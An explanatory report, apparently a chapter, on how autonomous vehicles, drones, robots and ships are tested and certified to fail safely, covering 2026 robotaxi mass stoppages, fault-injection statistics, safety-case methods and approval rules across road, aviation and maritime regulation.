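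In repeated tests at one dark junction, one of these taxis would stop, send its request and drive on after 30 seconds every time. This response is adequate for one vehicle but fails for the fleet, because a single event makes hundreds of vehicles need assistance at the same time. This is a common-cause failure in which every taxi and every assistant may be working as intended.

A time limit on waiting would help. After a minute without an answer, the taxi could park itself, so that waiting taxis would be at the kerb instead of in junctions. This works only if there is enough free kerb, and 680 taxis at 6 metres each need about 4 kilometres.

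### Mass stoppages in 2026

Fleets also stopped because of problems that more assistants would not have solved. The largest case was in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 robotaxis of Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless taxi service, stopped. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes vehicles that stopped without pulling over, some in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides.

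Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. According to a traffic officer cited by GDN Online, the doors could be opened, but some people hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. Stopping in a place like this makes it dangerous for passengers to get out. Police reported no injuries, although Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles hitting the stationary cars.

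The police blamed a "system failure", a term too broad to identify the cause. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) points to dependence on centralised cloud systems. EVMagz (2026) cites a Chinese report in which unnamed industry insiders suggest that a built-in safety response may have stopped the cars. The evidence for either explanation is thin. If the insiders are right, each car responded to a problem as its designers intended, but the designers had not allowed for all the cars detecting it at once on elevated roads. China later suspended new permits for Level 4 vehicles.

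After the 4 July fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A car with an empty battery cannot follow a path that a remote assistant suggests. The operator has to act earlier, for instance by keeping cars with little charge away from large scheduled events.

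Flooding caused another stoppage on 18 November 2026. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended service in the city after several cars blocked intersections, apparently because they would not drive through water. Each individual car should stop before deep water; in May, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio. But making every car more cautious about water also means that more of them will stop in the same storm.

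Cars that need retrieval form another queue for the operator to manage, and it moves far more slowly than the others. If ten crews each need half an hour per car, clearing 60 stranded taxis takes three hours, even if the crews' vans can get through the traffic. These figures are also illustrative, but an operator could publish the real ones as easily as Waymo published its number of assistants.

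## Testing the failure response and arguing that it is adequate

Real failures are too rare and varied for engineers to tell from them whether a response works. If the taxi has one hazardous failure in 10,000 hours, a fleet of 100 taxis that each drive 20 hours a day will have one about every five days, each time in different traffic and weather. Fault injection lets engineers choose the failure and the scene, and repeat both as often as they need. The taxi's figures below are illustrative.

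### A procedure for injecting faults

Engineers first sort the failures identified by hazard analysis into classes. Each class should contain failures that the taxi detects and handles in the same way, so that a successful test of one is evidence that the taxi can handle the others. Radar failure and camera failure might belong to the same class in daylight but not at night, when the taxi relies more on its radar.

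Perception errors are the hardest to list. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) offers prompts for listing them. The software might detect more objects than are present, or fewer, or only part of one. It might misclassify an object or detect it intermittently. The prompt "erroneous but credible" deserves many tests, because monitors are most likely to miss a plausible error.

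| Fault class | How to inject it | Most useful setting |
|---|---|---|
| Lost data | Unplug the radar or discard its messages | Real hardware, with its actual connectors and time limits |
| Plausible wrong data | Repeat an old reading, or shift every object by a metre | Recorded drives played into the taxi's own computers |
| Perception error | Alter the scene until the network misses or misclassifies somebody | Simulation, then dummies on a test track |
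| Computer or power failure | Crash a program or cut one power supply | A test bench, then a moving taxi on a track |
| Departure from the operational design domain | Add fog, flood water or a closed road | Simulation, then a track with sprinklers |
| Fleet-wide event | Switch off the traffic lights for 800 simulated taxis | Fleet simulation with real remote staff answering |

Engineers can inject thousands of faults in simulation, including ones that would endanger people on a street. Hardware tests reveal delays and electrical faults that the simulator leaves out. Field tests are slow, so engineers use them mainly to check the simulations and hardware tests. They might repeat 30 simulated radar failures on a wet track and compare the stopping distances. If the real taxi regularly needs 3 metres more, simulated runs with less than 3 metres to spare no longer count as successes.

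The point at which engineers inject an error also determines which monitors they can test. They can easily delete a pedestrian from the list of detected objects, which fairly tests a monitor that compares the list with radar. But the network's internal features will still be those of a correct detection, so a monitor that examines those features will find nothing unusual. To test that monitor, the engineers have to change the image, for example by adding low sun, until the network itself misses the pedestrian.

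### What to count

The test should measure how often the taxi detects the failure, how long it takes to respond, how often it reaches the intended safe state, and what harm the response causes. The choice of denominator can change the result considerably.

Suppose engineers inject 1,000 faults, of which 600 make no difference to the driving, perhaps because they corrupt a value the software never uses. The other 400 cause hazardous failures. The taxi detects 380 of these, 360 of them in time, and reaches the intended state in 350. A developer could report that 95% of the faults ended safely (950 of 1,000), or that the fallback succeeded in 97% of the cases detected in time (350 of 360). The safety case should use the share of all hazardous failures that the taxi handled, which is 350 of 400, or 87.5%.

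A mean response time of 0.7 seconds is of little use if one response in 20 takes 2 seconds, so engineers should compare each response time with the time available in that scene.

Engineers can measure the harm the response causes by running each simulated scene three times: without the fault, with the fault but no response, and with both. Suppose that 60 of 200 faults lead to a collision when the response is switched off and only 8 do when it is on. Comparing the runs scene by scene might show that 5 of the 8 collisions would have happened anyway and that the response caused the other 3, for instance by braking in front of a lorry. The runs without a fault show how often the taxi responds needlessly. Engineers should also count harms other than collisions, such as a safely stopped taxi blocking an ambulance.

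### A slipping gripper and a drone that must not crash

A successful fault injection may establish little, as the debris-removal robot described by Farrell and colleagues shows. The physical testbed had two robotic arms, one representing the service spacecraft and the other moving its target as if it were weightless. The team injected a fault by reducing the gripper's force to about 40 newtons, below the required minimum of 100, and the target slipped out while the arm was pulling it. Two monitors reported violations, one for the gripping force and one for the pulling distance.

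This shows that the monitors can detect the fault, but one detection in one trial shows only that the detection rate is at least 5%, with 95% confidence. The test was also easy, because the team lowered the quantity that one monitor directly measures. The monitors read log files after the run, so the robot could not respond to the detection. In the log, the loss of the target comes right after the low force reading, which suggests that a live monitor would have had little time to prevent the loss.

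The testbed was more informative about the requirements. The team had originally required a force of 180 newtons, the gripper's maximum, which it could not always reach. Based on experiments, they changed the requirement to a range of 100 to 180 newtons. They also reduced the minimum pulling distance because the real arm's safety mode did not allow the distance achieved in simulation. Such changes are reasonable if the robot is still safe under the new limits. An assessor should ask for evidence of that, since a team can eliminate any violation by relaxing the requirement.

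The mine-inspection drone returns home when it loses contact with its pilot, so there is a complete response to test. It flies through newly excavated tunnels that are unsafe for people. It cannot simply drop to the ground, even in an empty tunnel, because its lithium battery can overheat uncontrollably after a crash and ignite methane or coal dust (Ryan, 2024). The return flight is therefore a fail-operational function that has to work without satellite navigation, in poor light and with few landmarks.

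*Taking humans out of harm's way* (Hodge, Lewinska and colleagues) describes a testbed and safety case for the return function. According to Farrell and colleagues, the project combined laboratory flights with a simulator that models mines and obstacles, including people. It also analysed dependent failures, since the same dust or collision might both break the radio link and blind the cameras the drone needs to get home. The University of York also set the problem as a challenge for 34 people from York and the Oxford Robotics Institute. They worked in five teams from May to November on a return function with a safety case, and visited Boulby, a working polyhalite and salt mine.

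A tester can cut the radio link at any moment, so the difficulty is choosing when. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) addresses this with situation coverage, which measures the proportion of relevant situations that the tests include. Its framework generates varied test cases for the mine drone, monitors the drone's behaviour in flight and detects safety violations. Suppose engineers distinguish four tunnel widths, three levels of light, three levels of dust and five kinds of obstacle. That makes 180 situations, and a team that has cut the link in 150 of them has covered 83%. This figure measures the breadth of the testing, not its results, and it excludes any situation the engineers did not list, such as a tunnel whose roof has partly collapsed since the outward flight.

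### Why each class needs its own sample

A high overall success rate can hide a class of failures that the system handles badly. Suppose 90% of the taxi's hazardous failures are of a common class, such as lost sensor data, and the response succeeds in 99.9% of them. The other 10% are of a rarer class, such as misread scenes in heavy rain, and the response succeeds in only 80%. Out of 10,000 failures, the results are:

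| | Common class | Rare class | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Successful responses | 99.9% | 80% | 97.9% |
| Unhandled failures | 9 | 200 | 209 |

The rare class accounts for 200 of the 209 unhandled failures, or 96%. Making the response to the common class ten times more reliable would prevent only about 8 of them, whereas raising the success rate in the rare class from 80% to 90% would prevent 100.

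A test can easily miss this. Suppose the engineers make 299 injections, enough to support a 99% success rate if all succeed, but draw them all from the common class because unplugging a sensor is easy. There is a 74% chance that all 299 will succeed, and the engineers will then claim a 99% success rate for a response that fails twice as often as they claim. Even if three of the injections come from the rare class, the chance of a perfect result is still 38%.

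Sampling in proportion to real failures would put about 30 injections in the rare class. Some would almost certainly fail, so the engineers would know they had a problem but not how large it was. If 24 of the 30 succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate in that class would run from about 61% to 92%.

Separate samples for each class also let the operator update the overall success rate when conditions change. If a wet winter raises the rare class from 10% of failures to 30%, the overall rate falls from 97.9% to 93.9%. The operator can easily calculate this from the rates for each class, but would need new tests if only the pooled figure were available.

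The number of injections grows with the number of classes. Twenty classes with 299 injections each require 5,980, which is manageable in simulation but not on a track. Engineers can avoid testing the rarest classes by assuming that the response always fails for them. If a class accounts for one in 1,000 hazardous failures, this assumption adds only 0.1 percentage points to the estimated overall failure rate. This works only if they know how rare the class is and its consequences are no worse than those of the others.

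### From a planned scale to a set of requirements

A single grade for fail-safe ability would hide the same differences, and IEEE once planned to introduce one. An early abstract of IEEE 7009, its standard on fail-safe design, described a way to test and certify how well a system fails safely, with a grade "on a scale from weak to strong" and advice on improving a poor result. The abstract of the published standard, IEEE 7009-2024, repeats the surrounding sentences almost word for word but omits this part, so the working group seems to have dropped the scale.

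The published version sets a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms, and is meant for users and regulators as well as developers. Ken Wallace, who chairs the IEEE working group, calls it a "requirement-based framework". Under this framework, an assessor checks whether a design meets each requirement instead of grading the whole system. This seems the better choice, because a taxi may respond well to a dead radar but badly to a misread scene, and a single grade would not describe both. But checking a design against requirements does not show how often the response fails, so the developer still has to measure that for each class of failure.

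Wallace has also published the list of the 505 sources the group collected. Of these, 365 are systematic reviews and only 70 are individual empirical studies. The search terms included detection, diagnosis, monitoring, prediction and recovery, so the group evidently looked beyond the final safe state to the steps that lead to it. Wallace warns that a source's inclusion does not mean it influenced the standard.

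The same group is working on an extension, P7009.1, *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, which IEEE approved as a project in November 2024. It is to define capabilities for intervening when a system in operation behaves anomalously. These would form part of the operator's safety management system, which is how an organisation routinely finds and controls risks. A system can behave anomalously without having failed. The robotaxis that waited at San Francisco's dark junctions did so as a fleet, although each one may have been following its design. The extension would thus give operators duties that a standard for designers can hardly impose.

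### The SACE method

Engineers still have to turn test results into an argument. They can do this with SACE, an eight-stage method from the University of York that McDermid and colleagues summarised in 2024. Its stages cover the operating context, hazardous scenarios, the concept of safe operation, safety requirements, design, hazardous failures, operation outside the intended context, and verification. Each stage ends with a reusable pattern of claims and evidence that the developer fills in for the system. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It divides into one claim about operation inside the defined context and another about operation outside it.

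Stage 6 deals with hazardous failures, because a design can satisfy every safety requirement and still do something else that is dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a passenger shuttle that may drive too close to the footpath because its cameras work poorly when strong sunlight arrives at a sharp angle to the road. Engineers could not have found this failure before choosing the cameras, so they repeat the analysis at each level of design, from the whole vehicle down to its components. For every hazardous failure, they must change the design, restrict the operation or add a safety requirement, and they must check any design change for new failures.

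The developer then has to argue that the analysis found the right failures, that each has a mitigation, and that the mitigations are sufficient. The first claim is the easiest to challenge, because its evidence comes from the analysis whose completeness is in question. The developer can strengthen it with outside evidence, such as the share of recent failures on the road that were of a kind missing from the list. The argument for sufficiency also rests on the safety analysis. Injection results contribute mainly through Stage 8, where the developer verifies the added requirements.

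Stage 7 deals with a system that leaves its operational design domain while still operating autonomously. This can happen because the surroundings change without warning, as in a flash flood, or because the system fails to notice that it has crossed a boundary. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow, and cannot tell when sleet has turned into snow. Sometimes the system recognises the boundary but has nobody to hand over to, and continuing is the safest option left.

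The system often has to detect the boundary indirectly. For example, a car with a limit on rainfall might use the sensor that controls its wipers and treat the switch to fast wiping as the boundary. This is acceptable if the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit. The developer must examine four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each, the system might detect the boundary too early or too late, miss it or detect it falsely, or keep its conclusion for too short or too long a time. These three kinds of error in four situations give 12 combinations to analyse. Hawkins and colleagues note that tests alone may not be enough for a complex boundary.

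The next step is to look at changes of control. A system can be inside or outside its domain and can operate autonomously or not, which makes four states and 12 possible transitions. The system should never make the two transitions in which it starts to operate autonomously while outside its domain. The taxi would do this if it switched itself on after a night of heavy snow and drove out of the depot.

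Finally, the developer defines a strategy for minimising risk outside the domain and verifies that the system carries it out. A submersible that has sunk too deep can return to its permitted depth, but a car in weather outside its domain cannot change the weather, and a drone blown out to sea should not follow its usual landing procedure. The developer must also document which risks the people involved are prepared to bear. For a driverless car, the passengers and other road users bear the risk, while the engineers who build it judge whether it is acceptable.

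SACE has limits that matter for the taxi. It assumes that someone has already decided what "sufficiently safe" means, and it covers activities before the system enters service. It also concentrates on one autonomous system at a time, although it considers that system's interactions with others, so a developer could complete all eight stages for a single taxi without asking what happens when 800 taxis need help at once.

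### A safety case for the taxi

The argument for the operator's target of one harmful event per million hours again has two branches. One limits hazardous failures to one per 10,000 hours, and the other limits unsuccessful responses to 1%. The table lists the main claims and the most promising way to challenge each.

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct functioning | The specification covers the streets where the taxi drives | Scenario tests and road testing | The taxi meets a carnival float, which nobody specified |
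| Correct functioning | The tested software is the software in service | Version records | Engineers have retrained the perception network since the test |
| Correct functioning | Hazardous failures occur at most once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours without one | The reviewers looked only at emergency stops and missed silent failures |
| Failure | The list of failure classes is nearly complete | Several hazard analyses and a record of new kinds of failure | The latest incident fits no class |
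| Failure | The taxi detects each class in time | Injections for each class | The monitor uses the same perception as the driving software |
| Failure | The taxi reaches the intended state in at least 99% of hazardous failures | Success rates weighted by frequency | The weights come from a dry summer |
| Failure | The responses cause little harm | Runs without faults and a fleet simulation | Many taxis stop in the same street at once |

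A critic can also accept the evidence in both branches but dispute the step that combines them. Suppose half of the hazardous failures happen in heavy rain. The response succeeds 99.8% of the time in dry weather but only 90% in rain, and the engineers ran nearly all their injection tests on dry roads. Overall, the response then fails 5.1% of the time. At one hazardous failure per 10,000 hours, the taxi causes about five harmful events per million hours, although the tests seemed to support a rate of one.

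The argument is also weak where both branches rely on the same evidence. The operator may use one simulator to show that the taxi recognises pedestrians in rain and that it stops in time when it fails to recognise them. If the simulator overstates both the grip of wet roads and the visibility of pedestrians in rain, both branches fail together. This is a common-cause failure in the argument. Much as with hardware, the operator should support the failure branch with at least some evidence from a different source, such as fault-injection tests on a wet track.

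### Recording doubts and counter-evidence

People who build a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. The UL 4600 standard and Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 approach counter this tendency in different ways.

UL 4600 lists many topics that a safety case must address, along with common pitfalls. A developer may set many of the entries aside but must justify doing so, and an assessor independent of the development team reviews the result. The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurable conditions tied to claims. For example, the taxi's operator might tie its 99% claim to a limit on how often a response ends in the wrong state. If the taxis exceed that limit, the operator has evidence against the claim and must revisit it, even if nobody has been hurt.

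In Assurance 2.0, anyone who suspects that a claim is false, or that the evidence does not support it, can add that doubt to the argument as what Bloomfield and Rushby call a defeater. For example, an assessor might write beside the 99% claim that the engineers injected no faults in heavy rain. The engineers can then refute the doubt with new tests, narrow the claim to dry weather, or accept the doubt as residual and explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. The doubt and the answer both stay on record, so later reviewers do not have to rediscover them. The aim is a case so thorough that no credible new doubt would change the decision.

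Assurance 2.0 also calls for assessing how well evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One way to measure this is to divide the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. The 299 injections from the common class had a 74% chance of all succeeding, whether the taxi handles misread scenes well or badly. The ratio is therefore 1, and the test provides no evidence about misread scenes. An assessor who saw only that all 299 injections succeeded might not realize this.

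The two approaches guard against different mistakes. A team that never thinks of a person trapped under the taxi will not write a defeater about it, but a checklist entry on behaviour after a collision might prompt them to. A checklist helps less when a team has an answer for every entry but has not looked hard for reasons the answers might be wrong. A developer can use both, taking topics from UL 4600 and testing each answer with defeaters. With either method, a person still has to decide when an answer is good enough, so it matters that someone other than the developer makes that decision.

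### The ASCOS trial on a remotely piloted aircraft

The European research project ASCOS tried out a certification approach on a system whose purpose was to manage failures. In *ASCOS certification case study*, Delaigue, Heckmann and colleagues (2015) imagined a cargo aircraft about the size of an Airbus A320 with its pilot on the ground. An onboard failure management system would take over the pilot's work of watching for failures and deciding how to respond.

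The design has two levels. Each aircraft system handles its own simple faults, for instance by ignoring a bad altimeter and using the others. A central part monitors all the systems, sets priorities when their responses conflict, and decides whether to continue, divert or hand over to the remote pilot.

In fully autonomous mode, the system handles an emergency such as an engine fire immediately, with the remote pilot as a backup. For less urgent problems that call for action, it normally waits for the pilot to confirm before acting. This division is sensible while the link to the pilot works, but the system must also handle the loss of that link. It therefore needs a rule for less urgent problems that arise when the pilot cannot confirm.

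The safety argument had to show that the aircraft would be no less safe than an equivalent one with a pilot on board. Roelen, van der Geest and colleagues (2015) report in *WP4 Final Report* that the argument considered both how the failure management system could rescue the aircraft and how its own failure could endanger it. The scenarios included a system that reacts to a failure that does not exist, one that switches itself on or off without a command, and one that breaks down shortly before something else fails. Delaigue and colleagues analysed the last scenario separately for the cruise, the approach and the landing. The taxi's engineers could inject faults from the same list, for example by disabling the fallback and then the radar.

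The study covers much less than a full safety case. Its argument had five main claims, on specification, design, implementation, entry into service and continued operation, but the team developed only the first two in detail. They had no aircraft in which to inject faults. They also assumed that the system could automate all of the pilot's written instructions for failures, and that a certified device for avoiding other aircraft existed, although none did yet. The study is therefore evidence about the certification approach, not about whether such a system would work.

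The failure management study was a moderately successful test of the approach. Delaigue and colleagues found that the proposed structure of claims did not always match existing aviation standards, but they could adapt it. Roelen and colleagues drew 35 recommendations from this and three other case studies. Several of those from the failure management study are about agreement between organisations, because the aircraft's designer, the remote pilot and air traffic control can each make a different assumption about who acts after a failure. The study also concluded that aviation needed assurance levels for people, equivalent to those it assigns to software and equipment. The remote pilot's workload illustrates this need, because the study classed a large increase in it as hazardous, the second most severe of its four grades.

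## What approval rules demand of correct functioning and of safe failure

Approval rules set out what a developer must show before a system goes into service, so they are a good test of the claim that assurance favours correct functioning. A requirement to fail safely has little effect unless somebody has to prove that the system meets it. Three questions therefore apply to each rule: what the system must do normally, what it must do after a failure, and what proof the authority accepts.

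### Type approval for automated cars

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a model. A government authority examines sample vehicles and the maker's documents, and its approval then covers every vehicle of the same design.

UN Regulation No. 157, which dates from 2020, covers Level 3 cars on motorways and similar roads. In normal driving, the system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the regulation makes part of this measurable. Suppose a slower vehicle cuts in, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The automated car must avoid hitting it if the time to collision is longer than

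v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. A system that reacts in 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs exactly this long. If a lorry cuts in at 10 metres per second below the car's speed, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. To check this, a testing team needs only a track, a target vehicle and measuring equipment.

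The regulation also requires the car to stop after an unanswered takeover request, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared so that following drivers can react. At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes 9 seconds and 163 metres. The authority must simulate a failure in at least one electronic unit by feeding the system the signals that a faulty unit would produce, but it must not test several failures at once.

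Fault injection is therefore legally required for these cars, which counts against the claim. But one successful injection is very weak evidence of how often the response works, as with the debris-removal robot. The ban on combined failures may matter less than it seems to, because a power supply that feeds both radar and camera is a single unit. A tester could cut it and see whether the car copes with losing both sensors, but would first have to learn from the wiring diagram that they share a supply.

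The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 extends type approval to driverless vehicles such as robotaxis and shuttles. As adopted in 2022, it allowed only small series, which for cars means at most 1,500 of one type a year. It has separate requirements for ordinary traffic, critical situations, the boundaries of the operational design domain, and failures. In a minimal risk manoeuvre, the vehicle must stop in the safest possible place, normally decelerating at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and safety concept and also carries out tests.

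The EU regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing this directly would take 30 million hours without a death. A full year's allowance of 1,500 taxis, each driving 20 hours a day, would take 1,000 days to accumulate those hours, and the manufacturer needs approval before the taxis can carry passengers. The target can therefore guide an analysis, but test driving before approval can't show that a vehicle meets it.

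### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The same requirements appear in two legal forms, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries accept one another's approvals. No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition of approvals, and the United States, Canada and China were among the 13 countries that voted for it, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

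Neither vote immediately bound a manufacturer. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, explains that each country has to adopt a global technical regulation into its own rules, but may decline if it gives the forum its reasons. Reports disagree about when No. 185 would take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) forecast that the rules would enter into force within about a month, whereas The Korea Herald quotes the secretary of the responsible UN working party as expecting January 2027. The later date is more plausible for No. 185, because the 1958 agreement gives governments six months to object to a new regulation. If that date is right, No. 185 was not yet in force in October 2026.

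Under the new rules, an automated vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system and must show that its simulators and other test environments are credible. It must also submit a safety case supported by virtual, track and road tests. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules but regards them as a beginning, not proof that the technology works.

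According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the supplier AUTOCRYPT, a system that relies on a fallback user must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If the person does not respond, the system must bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition. A proposed amendment of May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have added a braking figure of 4 metres per second squared to an annex table.

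SAE objected that the draft did not define an unsafe place to stop, and pointed out that a vehicle can come into conflict with other road users on its way to the stop. Unless the safety case deals with both problems, a taxi could cut off a cyclist, park across a fire-station exit and still count as having reached its mitigated risk condition.

### Britain, the United States and California

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a human benchmark. The government must write a statement of safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than a comparison with the average of all drivers, which includes tired and drunk ones. If a vehicle can ask a person to take over, it must keep driving safely during the handover and deal safely with any failure to respond. For journeys without such a person, the Act provides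 for licensed operators.

The Act does not specify how to test any of this, leaving the proof to the safety principles and further regulations. The government planned to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

American federal law has no approval step; manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes research on how 81 of these standards apply to automated vehicles and other new designs. The standards cover things such as brakes, lights and airbags. They set no minimum quality for automated driving and require no automatic fallback.

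Standard No. 135 contains a very clear test of failure. A car with working brakes must stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. With one hydraulic circuit disabled, or without power assistance, it must stop within 168 metres. The test works for any design, and another laboratory can repeat it. Such a test is possible because brakes fail in a few well-known ways and a human driver supplies the rest of the response.

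California does require permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles finalised new rules on 28 April 2026, while the state utilities commission's separate rules for robotaxi services did not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Developers test with a safety driver, then without one, and then apply to deploy. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Applicants must also submit a safety case that covers hardware, software and readiness for operation.

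Even if a taxi drove all 50,000 miles without injuring anyone, this would show only, at 95% confidence, that it causes less than one injury per 17,000 miles or so. Kalra and Paddock's figure for human drivers is one reported injury per 1.3 million miles. The mileage requirement can reveal a vehicle that is clearly not ready, but nearly all the evidence that a vehicle is safe has to come from the safety case.

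Since 2012, Californian law has required an autonomous vehicle to be capable of coming to a complete stop if the autonomous technology fails and the operator does not or cannot take control. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian could do that, and so could the Waymo cars that blocked junctions during the blackout. The statute alone would not have excluded either, so a useful standard for stopping has to come from the safety case.

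### Aircraft and the severity of failure

Aviation rules limit how often a failure may happen according to how serious its effect would be. AC 25.1309-1B, the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 guidance on showing that the systems of a large aeroplane are safe enough, allows a major failure condition at most once in 100,000 flight hours on average, a hazardous one once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

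The 2024 rules also limit the chance that a hidden failure is already present to 1 in 1,000. This limit applies when the failure could go unnoticed for more than one flight, a second failure would then be catastrophic, and further redundancy is impractical. The taxi's second steering channel, which the operator tests every 20 hours, would be roughly at this limit.

Applicants cannot prove a rate of one in a billion by flying, so they calculate it by combining the failure rates of components in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a given accident. They look separately for single events that could disable redundant parts together, such as a burst tyre that cuts two sets of cables. They also use simulator and flight tests to check whether selected failures have the effects they assumed in the analysis.

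The method sets how strictly engineers must develop software by how severe the possible consequences are. It gives software no failure probability, because nobody can measure one that small. Under DO-178C, the main standard for this, software that could contribute to a catastrophe must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 at the lowest level that has any. Developers link every requirement to code and tests. At the highest level, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. They test abnormal inputs too, but always to show that the software meets its requirements.

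DO-178C on its own therefore fits the claim that assurance favours correctness, but the failure analysis under AC 25.1309-1B decides how strictly it applies.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much depends on the assessment of failure. Its flight-control software could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and false readings from that sensor contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had considered this sensor failure, as the rules required. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the nose-down command, but had not simulated the sensor failure along with the other alarms it would set off. The test therefore left out much of what made the real failure hard to handle.

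Machine learning fits this system poorly, because nobody writes a requirement for each weight in a neural network. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, issued guidance in 2024 and a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, so it does not cover aircraft that fly themselves without supervision.

Most of EASA's approach, which it calls learning assurance, concerns correctness. Developers must define the operational design domain, justify their training data and show that the network performs well on data it was not trained on. The 2024 guidance also calls for monitoring in operation and allows extra safeguards where learning assurance leaves too much uncertainty. This is sensible failure management if the safeguards do not depend on the same network.

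### Ships and the fallback state

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships on 21 May 2026. It has been available for voluntary use since 1 July, and gCaptain reports a target of July 2030 for adopting a mandatory version. IMO (2026) describes the code as goal-based, with safety and environmental standards equivalent to those for conventional ships.

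The code, annexed to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), distinguishes each system's operational design domain from the whole ship's operational envelope. Suppose an uncrewed ship loses one of its two radars in clear weather. The radar system is outside its domain, but if the ship can still operate safely within its envelope, the ship is only in a degraded state. If fog then prevents the ship from staying within its envelope, it must enter a predefined fallback state, such as holding position. If its thrusters fail while it is holding position, the crew ashore must activate a contingency plan, perhaps by calling tugs. A ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state is in an unsafe state.

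The requirements for ships address failure more fully than any of the road rules do. The fallback response must avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea, and the designers must define it in advance so that it can be tested. If the risk assessment shows a need, a ship must have more than one independent fallback state available throughout normal operation, such as anchoring and holding position. The assessment must also cover foreseeable events that affect several systems at once.

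The code requires that a fallback state not lead to an intolerable risk, which goes further than the usual definition of a minimal risk condition. But it defines intolerable risk only as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable. It also uses "fallback state" inconsistently. The chapter on system design equates the fallback state with continued operation at reduced performance, which the definitions would often class as a degraded state. An applicant could use this ambiguity to present an ordinary reduced mode as the extra layer of protection the code specifies.

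The code accepts simulation, component tests, whole-system tests and ship surveys as evidence. The applicant and the flag state agree on the criteria. The code does not specify which faults to inject, how many trials to run or what counts as a pass, so two flag states could accept very different evidence for similar ships.

The requirements for people seem harder to meet. Crew and remote operators must always be able and prepared to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". The experiments with drivers give little reason to expect this of people who have had nothing to do for hours, although there is usually more time to take over a ship in open water than a car.

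### General AI rules and weapons

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which providers may achieve through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Providers do not have to state how often a backup works, or even have one if they can make the system robust in another way. Article 14 adds that people overseeing the system must, where appropriate, be able to stop it in a safe state.

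The high-risk duties were originally due from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 15 still will not apply directly to the taxi, because the Act leaves cars, aircraft and ships mainly to their own approval rules. However, Article 15 can apply to software that controls a city's traffic lights, where a failure could strand the whole fleet.

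The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework calls for organisations to show before deployment that an AI system is safe and can fail safely, particularly when operating "beyond its knowledge limits". This wording covers systems that misinterpret their surroundings as well as those with broken parts, so it is more relevant to learned systems than many binding rules. The framework also calls for measures of how fast the organisation responds to failures, but each organisation chooses its own measures and tolerance for risk.

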